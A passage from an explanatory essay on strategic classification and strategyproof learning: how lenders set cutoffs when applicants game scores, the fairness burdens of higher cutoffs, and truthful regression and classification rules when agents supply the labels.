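Without checks, the lender has to pay a little over 0.4. If it detects 5 per cent of fakes, it has to pay only a little over 0.3, and if it detects more than 20 per cent, it doesn't have to pay anything. This is why a lender can do better by dividing its budget between audits and subsidies, as Estornell, Chen and colleagues found.

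The lender has to tie the subsidy to something it can verify, because otherwise people could collect it just by saying they have improved. Some of the money will also go to people who would have earned the credential anyway. And the subsidy pays off only if earning the credential makes people more likely to repay. If the credential only identifies people who were already reliable, the lender has paid to help applicants look more creditworthy without making them so.

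### Who pays for a higher cut

When the added points are false, a higher cutoff burdens qualified applicants. Milli and colleagues also compare this burden across groups. They define the social gap as the difference between two groups in the average cost a qualified member must bear to be accepted.

A gap can arise even if the groups have identical features. Suppose each added point costs members of one group 1 and members of the other 1.5. At a cut of 6, qualified members of the two groups face average costs of 0.1 and 0.15. At 7, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.2. In general, if costs are κ times as high in the second group, the gap is (κ − 1) times the first group's burden, and it never shrinks as the cut rises.

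The other source of a gap is that qualified members of one group tend to look worse on paper. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in a job application, which may suggest carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone still learning the language. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, every increase in the cut then widens the gap.

They illustrate this with 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, where lenders typically require a 58 for their best interest rates. Borrowers count as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers across the whole range. When Milli and colleagues assumed that raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone, the gap in burden between the two groups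 grew steadily as the required score rose. It grew faster when they assumed that raising a score is harder for everyone, or harder for Black borrowers than for white ones.

The difference in scores comes from real data, but the costs are assumed, so the exercise does not measure the burden in dollars or hours. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about credit scores for any single-threshold rule, and considers separate thresholds for the two groups as a remedy. A lower threshold for the disadvantaged group can close the gap, but designers can rarely treat people differently by race or another protected attribute.

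### A subsidy that leaves both groups worse off

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) examines who suffers from the designer's mistakes. Suppose one group can alter its data more easily than another, and the designer must use the same rule for both. Every sensible rule then accepts some unqualified members of the first group and refuses some qualified members of the second, unless it gets one of the groups entirely right.

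In the example of the lender whose applicants could add either 1 or 3 points, a published cutoff of 7 wrongly accepts only applicants who are good at gaming and wrongly refuses only those who are bad at it. If richer applicants are better at gaming, as they are when families pay for test coaching, these errors increase the advantage that richer applicants already have.

Hu and colleagues constructed a case in which the obvious remedy, helping the high-cost group with its expenses, harms everyone except the designer. Features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the groups are equally large, and acceptance is worth 1. Raising a feature from x to y costs the first group (8√y + y) − (8√x + x) and the second group 12√y − 12√x. Members of the first group are qualified from 0.4 upwards and members of the second from 0.3, as might happen if a test understated the second group's ability.

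| | No subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Published cut | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Share of the second group's costs that the designer pays | 0% | 44% |
| Unqualified members of the first group accepted | Those from 0.272 to 0.4 | None |
| Qualified members of the second group refused | None | Those from 0.3 to 0.348 |

Without the subsidy, a higher cut would shut out too many qualified people in the second group. The subsidy lets those people raise their scores further, so the designer raises the cut to keep out the unqualified members of the first group. The error rate falls from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent. But a member of the second group at 0.35, who used to spend 0.47 to get in, now spends 0.99 even after the subsidy. Someone at 0.4 used to get in without altering their data and now has to spend 0.71.

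This subsidy pays for alterations that don't change a person's qualifications, unlike a subsidy for a useful course. The harm also depends on the designer's freedom to change the standard, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a designer who pays the subsidy but keeps the old standard avoids the harm. A regulator who wanted to help the second group would therefore have to set the standard as well as the payment. In some cases, both groups and the designer would be better off if nobody could alter their features.

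### When accuracy favours low scores

In the models of Milli and Hu and their colleagues, people are qualified or not before the designer acts. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, let people choose. Each person can comply, which means doing what the designer is trying to detect, such as putting their finances in order. Compliance has a personal cost c, and the designer sees only a noisy score that tends to be higher for those who comply. If acceptance is worth r, a person complies when

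c ≤ r × (acceptance rate among compliers − acceptance rate among the rest).

A rule that accepts high scores makes the bracket positive and encourages compliance, while one that accepts low scores makes it negative. Even a designer who wants accurate decisions does not always choose a rule that accepts high scores.

In their first example, r is 4, and costs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Sixteen per cent of people have negative costs and would comply without any reward. Scores average 1 for people who comply and 0 for those who don't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

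| | Best rule that accepts high scores | Best rule that accepts low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted scores | Above −0.26 | Below −1.55 |
| People who comply | 91% | 7% |
| Correct decisions | 85% | 87% |

A noisy score is least helpful when half the population complies, because the designer then has no other information. Pushing compliance towards 0 or 100 per cent makes it easier to guess whether each person complies. Few people here comply unprompted, so it is easier to push compliance down than up. The second rule gives a small reward for not complying and then refuses nearly everyone, which is usually correct because nearly everyone is now unqualified. It accepts about 6 per cent of people, almost all of whom it should have refused.

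Penn and Patty prove that some single cut-off is always the best rule in this setting, even if the designer can accept only a limited number of people. The rule accepts either the people who score above the cut-off or those who score below it. A designer with the same aim for two populations can therefore give them opposite incentives if their costs differ, raising compliance in one and lowering it in the other.

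The best rule changes again if people can cheat, which is easier than complying and produces a score between those from complying and doing nothing. For bell-shaped scores and some other common families, the best rule has either one cut-off or two. In one example, accepting only scores between 0.85 and 1.08 is right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the best single cut-off. This band accepts 7.9 per cent of cheaters, 5.8 per cent of people who do nothing and 5.4 per cent of those who comply. It draws 18 per cent of the population into cheating and leaves only 6.5 per cent complying, so refusing almost everybody is again a good guess. In another example, the best rule refuses only a middle band. Accepting some low scores makes cheating less worthwhile, so the share of cheaters falls from 35 to 21 per cent, and accuracy rises by one percentage point.

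The gains in accuracy are tiny, and a lender's shareholders would soon object if it advertised loans for people with bad scores. I take the examples to be a criticism of accuracy as an aim.

 They also show which aims are safe.

Accuracy is a flawed aim because, once the designer has refused someone, accuracy is higher if that person is unqualified. Penn and Patty prove that rewarding low scores is never the best policy if the designer's aims meet two conditions. The designer must value a complier at least as much as a non-complier, whatever the decision, and must not prefer the wrong decision for both compliers and non-compliers.

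A lender who gains 5 from a good loan, loses 20 on a bad one and gets nothing from a refusal meets both conditions. So does any designer who accepts people only when they are sufficiently likely to be qualified, which for this lender means at least 80 per cent likely. By contrast, a designer who counts all errors equally can benefit from discouraging good behaviour, even though that aim looks neutral.

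### How people read a published score

All these results assume that people work out their best response. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested this assumption on 100 people in the United States, recruited online in September 2024. Participants advised a family member on how to divide ten hours of preparation for a college application that an AI system would score. A bar chart showed the true weight of each feature. The first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each.

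Each participant saw one of four versions, with two or four features and with similar or unequal weights.

| Version | Participants | Found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four features, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, participants spread their time too thinly. The best plan put eight hours into the most important feature, but participants fell short by an average of 2.1 hours with two features and 4.1 hours with four. In the four-feature version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important feature, though the best plan gave it none. When the weights were similar, participants who made mistakes put too much time into the feature with the lowest starting score.

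The participants had no application at stake and spent about five and a half minutes on the survey, so real applicants may do better. But the task was simpler than most real ones because the chart was accurate and complete. The result poses a problem for Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach, which relies on people noticing how the weights favour one kind of effort.

Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that mistakes of this kind can hurt the designer, even though clumsy applicants are worse at gaming. A cutoff of 7 works only if a creditworthy applicant at 5.5 reaches it. If that applicant misjudges the weights and stops at 6.8, the lender loses a good customer. The designer is worse off when more qualified people than unqualified people fall short in this way. *Beyond Rational Illusion* proposes training classifiers on responses predicted by prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge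 gains, losses and probabilities.

### Choosing between accuracy, profit and applicants' welfare

Real applicants are a mixture of gamers and improvers, and the best cut depends on the mixture. In the earlier lender example, where true scores run from 0 to 10, suppose a share q of the people who add points do so by really improving. The lender makes no errors with a cut of 7. If it lowers the cut to 5, it also accepts the fifth of applicants who start between 3 and 5, and a share 1 − q of these will default.

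A lender who cares only about accuracy chooses a cut of 7 unless q is exactly 1. If the lender gains 5 from each good loan and loses 20 on each bad one, the profit per applicant is 2.5 at a cut of 7 and 5q − 1.5 at a cut of 5, so the lower cut is more profitable when q exceeds 0.8. Applicants prefer a cut of 5 whatever q is. They gain an average of 0.4 each from the lower cut, where a loan is worth 2. Half of this gain goes to people who would otherwise be refused, and half to creditworthy people who no longer have to raise their scores. The figure leaves out the harm that a default does to the borrower. Milli and colleagues give this harm as a reason for not counting unqualified applicants' costs in the social burden.

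Milli and colleagues recommend a cutoff between the two extremes, depending on the setting. They mention disaster relief, where the people who qualify are least able to bear an extra burden, but false claims use up scarce aid. The case for a low cutoff is strongest when improvement is common, because applicants' effort then produces something of value.

The lender can estimate q by trying a cut of 6. Everyone who starts between 4 and 6 then ends up at exactly 6. Half of them were creditworthy already, so if 10 per cent of the whole group default, 20 per cent of the other half were gaming, and q is 0.8. A lender who stays at 7 never learns q, because nobody who starts below 5 tries to reach that cut.

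## When agents supply the training labels

In the lender's problem, the training labels were correct, and the problem arose only when new applicants reacted to the published rule. Some designers have to get the labels from people who care how the model will use them. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) describes how the fashion chain Zara predicts each shop's weekly demand partly from past sales and partly from the quantities shop managers request. A manager's pay depends largely on the shop's own sales. According to an account the paper quotes, managers often asked for more than they needed, especially when a popular article might run out. A search engine that pays people to rate web pages has a similar problem. For the query "jaguar", an animal lover may rate the car maker's site unfairly low, and a car enthusiast may do the opposite.

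In the basic model, the features are public and unalterable. Each agent privately knows some labels and wants the fitted model to match those labels as closely as possible. The designer has only the agents' reports to go on and tries to keep the total disagreement small without paying anyone. Loan applicants all want acceptance, so only constant rules keep them honest when lying takes no effort and carries no penalty. The animal lover and the car enthusiast want different things, as bidders in an auction do, so a rule can use their reports and still keep them honest, even if lying is just as easy and nobody audits them.

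### A mean and a median

Suppose a head office sends the same number of boxes to three shops that need 2, 4 and 9. If it sends the average of the managers' reports, each shop gets 5 boxes when the managers report honestly. But the manager who needs 9 can raise the average to 9 by reporting 21. The manager who needs 2 then has a reason to report a number far below 2, and if the form sets no limits, the exaggeration never stops.

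If the head office sends the median, each shop gets 4. The manager who needs 9 can't raise the median by reporting more, and reporting less than 4 would only lower it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the manager who needs 2, and the third manager already gets the right number. Managers can't all gain by lying together either. To push the median above 4, somebody who needs 4 or fewer has to report more than 4, and that person ends up worse off. A rule is called group strategyproof if any joint lie that helps one member of a group hurts another.

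The mean and the median are both examples of ERM. The mean minimises the sum of squared errors, so a report has more influence on the result the further away it is. The median minimises the sum of absolute errors, so every report has equal influence and only the side it is on matters. Using the median to keep reports honest adds little error in this example, raising the sum of squared errors from 26 to 29.

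The other two reports set the range of results that a manager can bring about. For the manager who needs 9, the range runs from 2 to 4. If she reports a number inside it, that number becomes the result, and otherwise the result is the nearer end of the range. Hervé Moulin proved that every truthful rule for a single agent and a single number works like this, although the range may be infinitely wide or a single point. He also found every truthful rule that treats n agents alike. Each takes the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed numbers, called phantoms. If two phantoms are at 3, one is infinitely low and one is infinitely high, the infinite ones cancel out and the shops get the median of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, which is 3. A head office can therefore pull the result towards a number it considers sensible without giving anyone a reason to lie.

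All this assumes that each manager has an ideal number and likes the result less the further it is from that number. A manager who always wants more stock would report the highest possible figure even under the median, and would be in the same position as a loan applicant. Zara's managers may well have been closer to this case.

### Fitting a function to one label per agent

Shops usually differ, so the head office would rather fit a function of something public, such as floor area. Dekel and colleagues proved that ERM with absolute errors is still group strategyproof when each agent supplies one label and cares only about the prediction at that point. The class of functions must be convex, like the class of straight lines, and the rule needs a fixed way to break ties when several functions fit equally well, such as choosing the smallest function by some measure of size.

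The proof supposes that a group's lies change the fitted function from f to g and that none of the liars is worse off. During a tiny move from f towards g, each liar's true and false labels are on the same side of the prediction. (We can assume that the false label equals g's prediction, because such a report would also lead to g.) The move therefore changes a liar's absolute error by the same amount for both labels. Since f was the best fit to the true labels, the move cannot reduce the total error on them, so it cannot reduce the total error on the false labels either. In a convex class, a function that no small move improves is the best one overall. So f also fits the false labels best, and the tie-breaking rule picks it again despite the lies.

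With squared errors, the argument fails because a small change in the prediction changes the loss more when the label is further away. For any convex loss that eventually grows faster than in proportion to the error, some set of true labels gives an agent a reason to lie, unless the class has only one function or can fit every possible set of labels exactly. Agents can also gain by lying when the loss grows more slowly than the error. Suppose four agents have labels 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the designer chooses the constant that minimizes the sum of the square roots of the errors. The best constant is 2, but if the agent with label 6 reports 4, the best constant becomes 4, which is twice as close to that agent's true label.

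### Agents who hold several labels

Minimizing absolute error no longer guarantees truthful reports when an agent controls several labels. Suppose one agent has the labels 1, 1 and 0, another has 0, 0 and 1, and the designer has to fit a constant to all six. The labels are evenly split, and the tie-breaking rule chooses 0, which is wrong for two of the first agent's three labels. If the first agent reports 1, 1 and 1 instead, the constant changes to 1, which is wrong for only one of its true labels.

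VCG payments failed for loans, but they would solve this problem for any loss function because each agent's error here depends only on that agent's own labels. Dekel and colleagues look for rules without payments because collecting money from internet users is often impractical and groups of agents can manipulate VCG.

An alternative, project-and-fit, first replaces each agent's labels with the predictions of the function that fits them best, then fits one function to all the replaced labels. In the example, the first agent's labels become 1, 1 and 1 without the agent having to lie. When the functions being fitted are constants, or straight lines through the origin with one feature, the method is group strategyproof and its total absolute error is at most 3 times the smallest possible.

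The factor of 3 comes from counting labels. If the method chooses the constant a, at least half of the replaced labels are at or below a. Each is the median of some agent's true labels, so at least half of the true labels behind them are also at or below a. Therefore at least a quarter of all true labels are at or below a, and by the same argument at least a quarter are at or above a. If the best constant is higher than a by d, choosing a adds an error of at most d on at most three quarters of the labels, while choosing the best constant adds an error of d on at least a quarter. The remaining errors are the same for both, so the ratio cannot exceed 3.

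No truthful rule without payments can guarantee a smaller factor for these functions. Project-and-fit is no longer truthful for lines that need not pass through the origin. Dekel and colleagues conjectured that for weighted sums of two or more features, with at least three labels per agent, the only truthful rules that can produce every function are dictatorships, which fit only one agent's labels. A dictatorship can be worse than the best function by an arbitrarily large factor.

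### A strike vote with two possible outcomes

In classification, the labels are only yes or no. *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) begins with a committee that must decide whether a university's teaching assistants should continue a strike. Each member reports how many assistants in one department support the strike, and the committee follows the overall majority. If 60 per cent of the economists oppose the strike, their representative can serve most of them better by claiming that all of them oppose it.

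The committee can remove this incentive by counting each department as if all its members agreed with its majority. The number of assistants who disagree with the decision is then at most 3 times the minimum, and no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee less. To see why, take two departments of 101 assistants each and three situations:

| Situation | Department 1, for and against | Department 2, for and against |
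|---|---|---|
| A | 101 and 0 | 50 and 51 |
| B | 101 and 0 | 0 and 101 |
| C | 51 and 50 | 0 and 101 |

Department 1 always prefers the strike, and department 2 always opposes it. If a rule decided differently in A and B, department 2 could get its way by reporting the numbers from the other situation. Department 1 could do the same if the rule decided differently in B and C. A truthful rule therefore makes the same decision in all three. If it decides to strike, 151 people disagree in C, where only 51 would have disagreed with not striking. If it decides against the strike, the same numbers arise in A. With larger departments, the ratio between the two numbers can be brought arbitrarily close to 3.

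A lottery reduces the factor to 2. The committee counts the departments as before and chooses each side with a probability proportional to the square of its support. If support is split 60 to 40 per cent, the committee chooses the larger side about 69 per cent of the time.

### Drawing a dictator at random

With more than two possible classifiers, the outcome depends on whether the agents label the same points. Meir and colleagues imagine a company that trains a spam filter on the last 1,000 emails sent to all employees. Every manager goes through the same emails and labels each one as work or spam. A research manager who thinks 90 per cent of the sales department's messages are useless may label them all as spam, and the sales manager may label none of them that way.

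A deterministic rule can pick one manager in advance and fit the filter to that manager's labels. The rule is truthful because the chosen manager gets the best available filter and the others have no influence. If all n managers count equally, the error is at most 2n − 1 times the smallest possible. Suppose 19 of 20 managers agree on everything and the chosen one disagrees with them about every message. The best filter contradicts 5 per cent of the labels, and the chosen manager's filter contradicts 95 per cent, 19 times as many.

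For some classes of classifiers, every deterministic truthful rule has a worst-case factor that grows in proportion to n. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. The theorem implies that if people may rank three or more options in any order, a deterministic truthful rule under which every option can win must be a dictatorship.

Choosing the dictator at random is also truthful, and it limits the average error. In the example with 20 managers, the filter contradicts 5 per cent of the labels in nineteen draws out of twenty and 95 per cent in the other. The average is 9.5 per cent, or 1.9 times the minimum. *Strategyproof Classification with Shared Inputs*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, had already shown that, for any class of classifiers, the error from a random dictator is on average within a constant factor of the minimum.

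When managers count equally, the factor is 3 − 2/n. The proof treats disagreement as a distance, the share of messages on which two sets of labels differ. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality. Suppose the rule draws manager i, and consider how far i's filter is from the labels of manager j:

1. Go from i's filter to i's labels, from there to the best overall filter, and then to j's labels.
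2. The first step is no longer than the distance from i's labels to the best overall filter, because no available filter fits i better than i's own.
3. The whole route is therefore at most twice i's distance from the best filter plus j's distance from it.

Averaged over all i and j, the three parts add up to 3 times the error of the best filter. The factor falls from 3 to 3 − 2/n because, when i and j are the same person, the distance is at most one of these parts.

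A random dictator's average error can come close to this bound. Suppose three managers label 101 messages, and the filter can only keep everything or block everything. One manager labels 51 messages as work and 50 as spam, and the other two label everything as spam. Blocking everything contradicts 51 of the 303 labels, which is the minimum. A random dictator contradicts 51 labels two times in three and 252 otherwise, an average of 118. That is 2.31 times the minimum, and the bound for three managers is 2.33. For some classes of classifiers, no truthful rule, even one that uses a lottery, can guarantee a factor smaller than 3 − 2/n.

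A factor of 3 is useful only when the best classifier is very good. It guarantees an error rate of at most 6 per cent if the best rate is 2 per cent, but is almost no help if the best rate is 40 per cent. Meir and colleagues put the limit of usefulness at a best rate of about 5 to 10 per cent. The guarantee is also an average over the draw, so a company that draws the one manager who disagrees with everybody could end up with a much higher error rate.

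Honesty is harder to guarantee when managers label only a sample of the messages the filter will handle. A manager who considers most sales messages spam may happen to receive a sample of useful ones, and would then get a better filter by mislabelling them. With enough messages, such samples become rare, and the factor of 3 − 2/n holds up to a small added error, provided that managers don't lie for tiny gains. The company needs fewer messages if managers instead choose whatever labels lead to the filter they like best, because they then correct for unrepresentative samples. The number of messages required no longer grows with the number of managers.

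### Truthful regression with many features

Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, again consider agents who each hold one numerical label, and ask which linear rules other than absolute-error ERM are truthful. One family still uses absolute errors, but weights agents differently based on public information and adds a convex penalty like those used to reduce overfitting. When the rule chooses a single number, suitable penalties reproduce all of Moulin's phantoms. However, some rules related to the median are no longer truthful when there are several features. For example, choosing the 40th percentile of a list of reports is truthful, but fitting a 40th-percentile regression is not.

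Their other family starts from the resistant line, an old method in statistics. The designer splits the agents into a left group and a right group by their public feature and finds the line for which the median residual in each group is zero. A residual is the label minus the prediction. Suppose six shops have these floor areas and needs:

| | Left group | | | Right group | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
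| Floor area | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Need | 0 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

The resistant line predicts a need equal to the floor area, and each group has one shop above the line, one below it and one on it. The largest shop needs 12 but gets 9. Reporting 20 wouldn't help, since its true need is already above the line. Under least squares, the shop would get about 9.9 by reporting honestly, but could get exactly 12 by reporting about 16.7.

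With d features, the designer needs d + 1 groups of agents and can choose any percentile for each group in place of the median. The fitted surface must make the residual at that percentile zero in every group. Chen and colleagues call these rules generalised resistant hyperplanes. With no features, there is one group, and the rule picks a percentile of the reports, such as the median. The groups must be well separated to guarantee exactly one such surface, meaning that however one divides some or all of them into two camps, a flat boundary in the space of public features can separate the camps. This condition comes from work on the ham sandwich theorem, the result that a single straight cut can halve three objects at once.

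The same condition makes the rules group strategyproof. Suppose a joint lie changes the fitted surface. The old and new surfaces cross along a flat boundary, and the separation ensures that at least one group lies entirely on one side of it. Everyone in that group then has, say, a higher prediction than before. If the agents who were on or below the old surface had all reported truthfully, they would all be strictly below the new one, which would put the chosen percentile below zero. At least one of them must therefore have lied. That liar's prediction was already at or above the true label and is now further from it.

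Chen and colleagues don't know whether, with two or more features, a designer can always form separated groups that each contain a fixed share of the agents. They also showed that some of the rules Perote and Perote-Peña had proposed as truthful, a broad family of lines based on repeated medians, let agents gain by lying. In one counterexample, an agent whose true label is 3 raises the prediction from 1 to 1.8 by reporting 1.8. Under stricter conditions, the rules are truthful and belong to the resistant-line family.

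A truthful rule need not be group strategyproof, meaning that agents may still gain by lying together. With two agents, the designer can choose the line that assigns each agent the label the other reported. Neither agent can affect their own prediction, so neither gains by lying alone. But if each reports the other's true label, both get the predictions they want.

### How much accuracy truthful regression gives up

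Chen and colleagues compare truthful rules with least squares by the sum of squared errors. They show that, for some arrangements of four or more agents, no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee less than twice the smallest possible sum. In their example, all agents but one have a label of 0, and the last is far away with a label of Y. The least squares line has a total squared error of Y²/2. They place the distant agent so that any line through its label has a total squared error of at least Y².

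Least squares moves part of the way towards an extreme report, which gives agents a reason to exaggerate. A truthful rule cannot compromise in this way. As with Moulin's single number, the others' reports fix a window for the distant agent's prediction. If the top of the window is above 0 and Y equals it, the line passes through Y and the error is at least Y². If the top is at or below 0, then for any positive Y the distant agent's error alone is at least Y².

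In 2018, the guarantee for absolute-error ERM was only a factor of n, the number of agents. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a deterministic, group strategyproof rule whose squared error is at most d + 1 times the minimum for a regression with d parameters. For a line with a slope and an intercept, that is a factor of 3, however many agents there are. Randomized rules cannot improve on this guarantee if honesty has to be best whatever the random draw. If honesty only has to be best on average, the factor is still d + 1 when agents care about their own squared error. When they care about their own absolute error, it drops to 2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1), where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up.

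| Parameters | Honesty best whatever the draw | Honesty best on average, agents care about absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.75 |
| 21 | 22 | 1.92 |

For a model with twenty features and an intercept, a factor of 22 is a weak guarantee. But that is the worst case, and the factor may be much smaller on ordinary data. For the three shops, the ratio was only 29 to 26.

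### People who review each other

Sellers on a trading site, authors at a conference and employees in a firm may all have to rate one another. Like loan applicants, they all want the same label, but their information is about other people. If a trading site ranked sellers by average review, each seller would do best to give all rivals terrible reviews. A rule can avoid this and still use everyone's reports, as long as nobody's report affects their own label. *Incentive-Compatible Classification* (Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz, 2019) studies how well such rules can identify the top fraction α of agents by average review.

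When agents can review almost everybody, no rule does better than one that ignores the reviews. If α is at least one half, the best rule accepts everyone, and if α is smaller, it decides on each agent by coin toss. An agent who can review that many others can enter the top group by giving enough rivals bad reviews, so whether the agent belongs there depends on the agent's own reviews, which the rule must ignore.

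A better rule exists when each agent reviews only a negligible share of the others. Its decision about an agent doesn't depend on the reviews that agent actually wrote. It accepts agents who would be in the top group whatever reviews they wrote, rejects those who would be outside it in every case, and tosses a coin for the rest. The table gives the share of agents that the best rule classifies correctly in the worst case, for large populations.

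| Size of the top group | Almost unlimited reviews | Few reviews each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | Between 60% and 80% |
| 70% | 70% | Between 85% and 92.5% |

The coin toss can beat refusing everyone even when the top group is only 20 per cent, because Babichenko and colleagues count tied agents as part of that group. If everybody has the same score, everybody belongs to it, and a rule that refuses them all is always wrong. If ties were excluded, refusing everyone would be right 80 per cent of the time, which is better than the coin toss and the 60 per cent that their rule guarantees. Their rule is more convincing when the top group is larger. It is also more convincing for a conference where each reviewer sees five papers out of thousands than for a team of ten who all rate one another.
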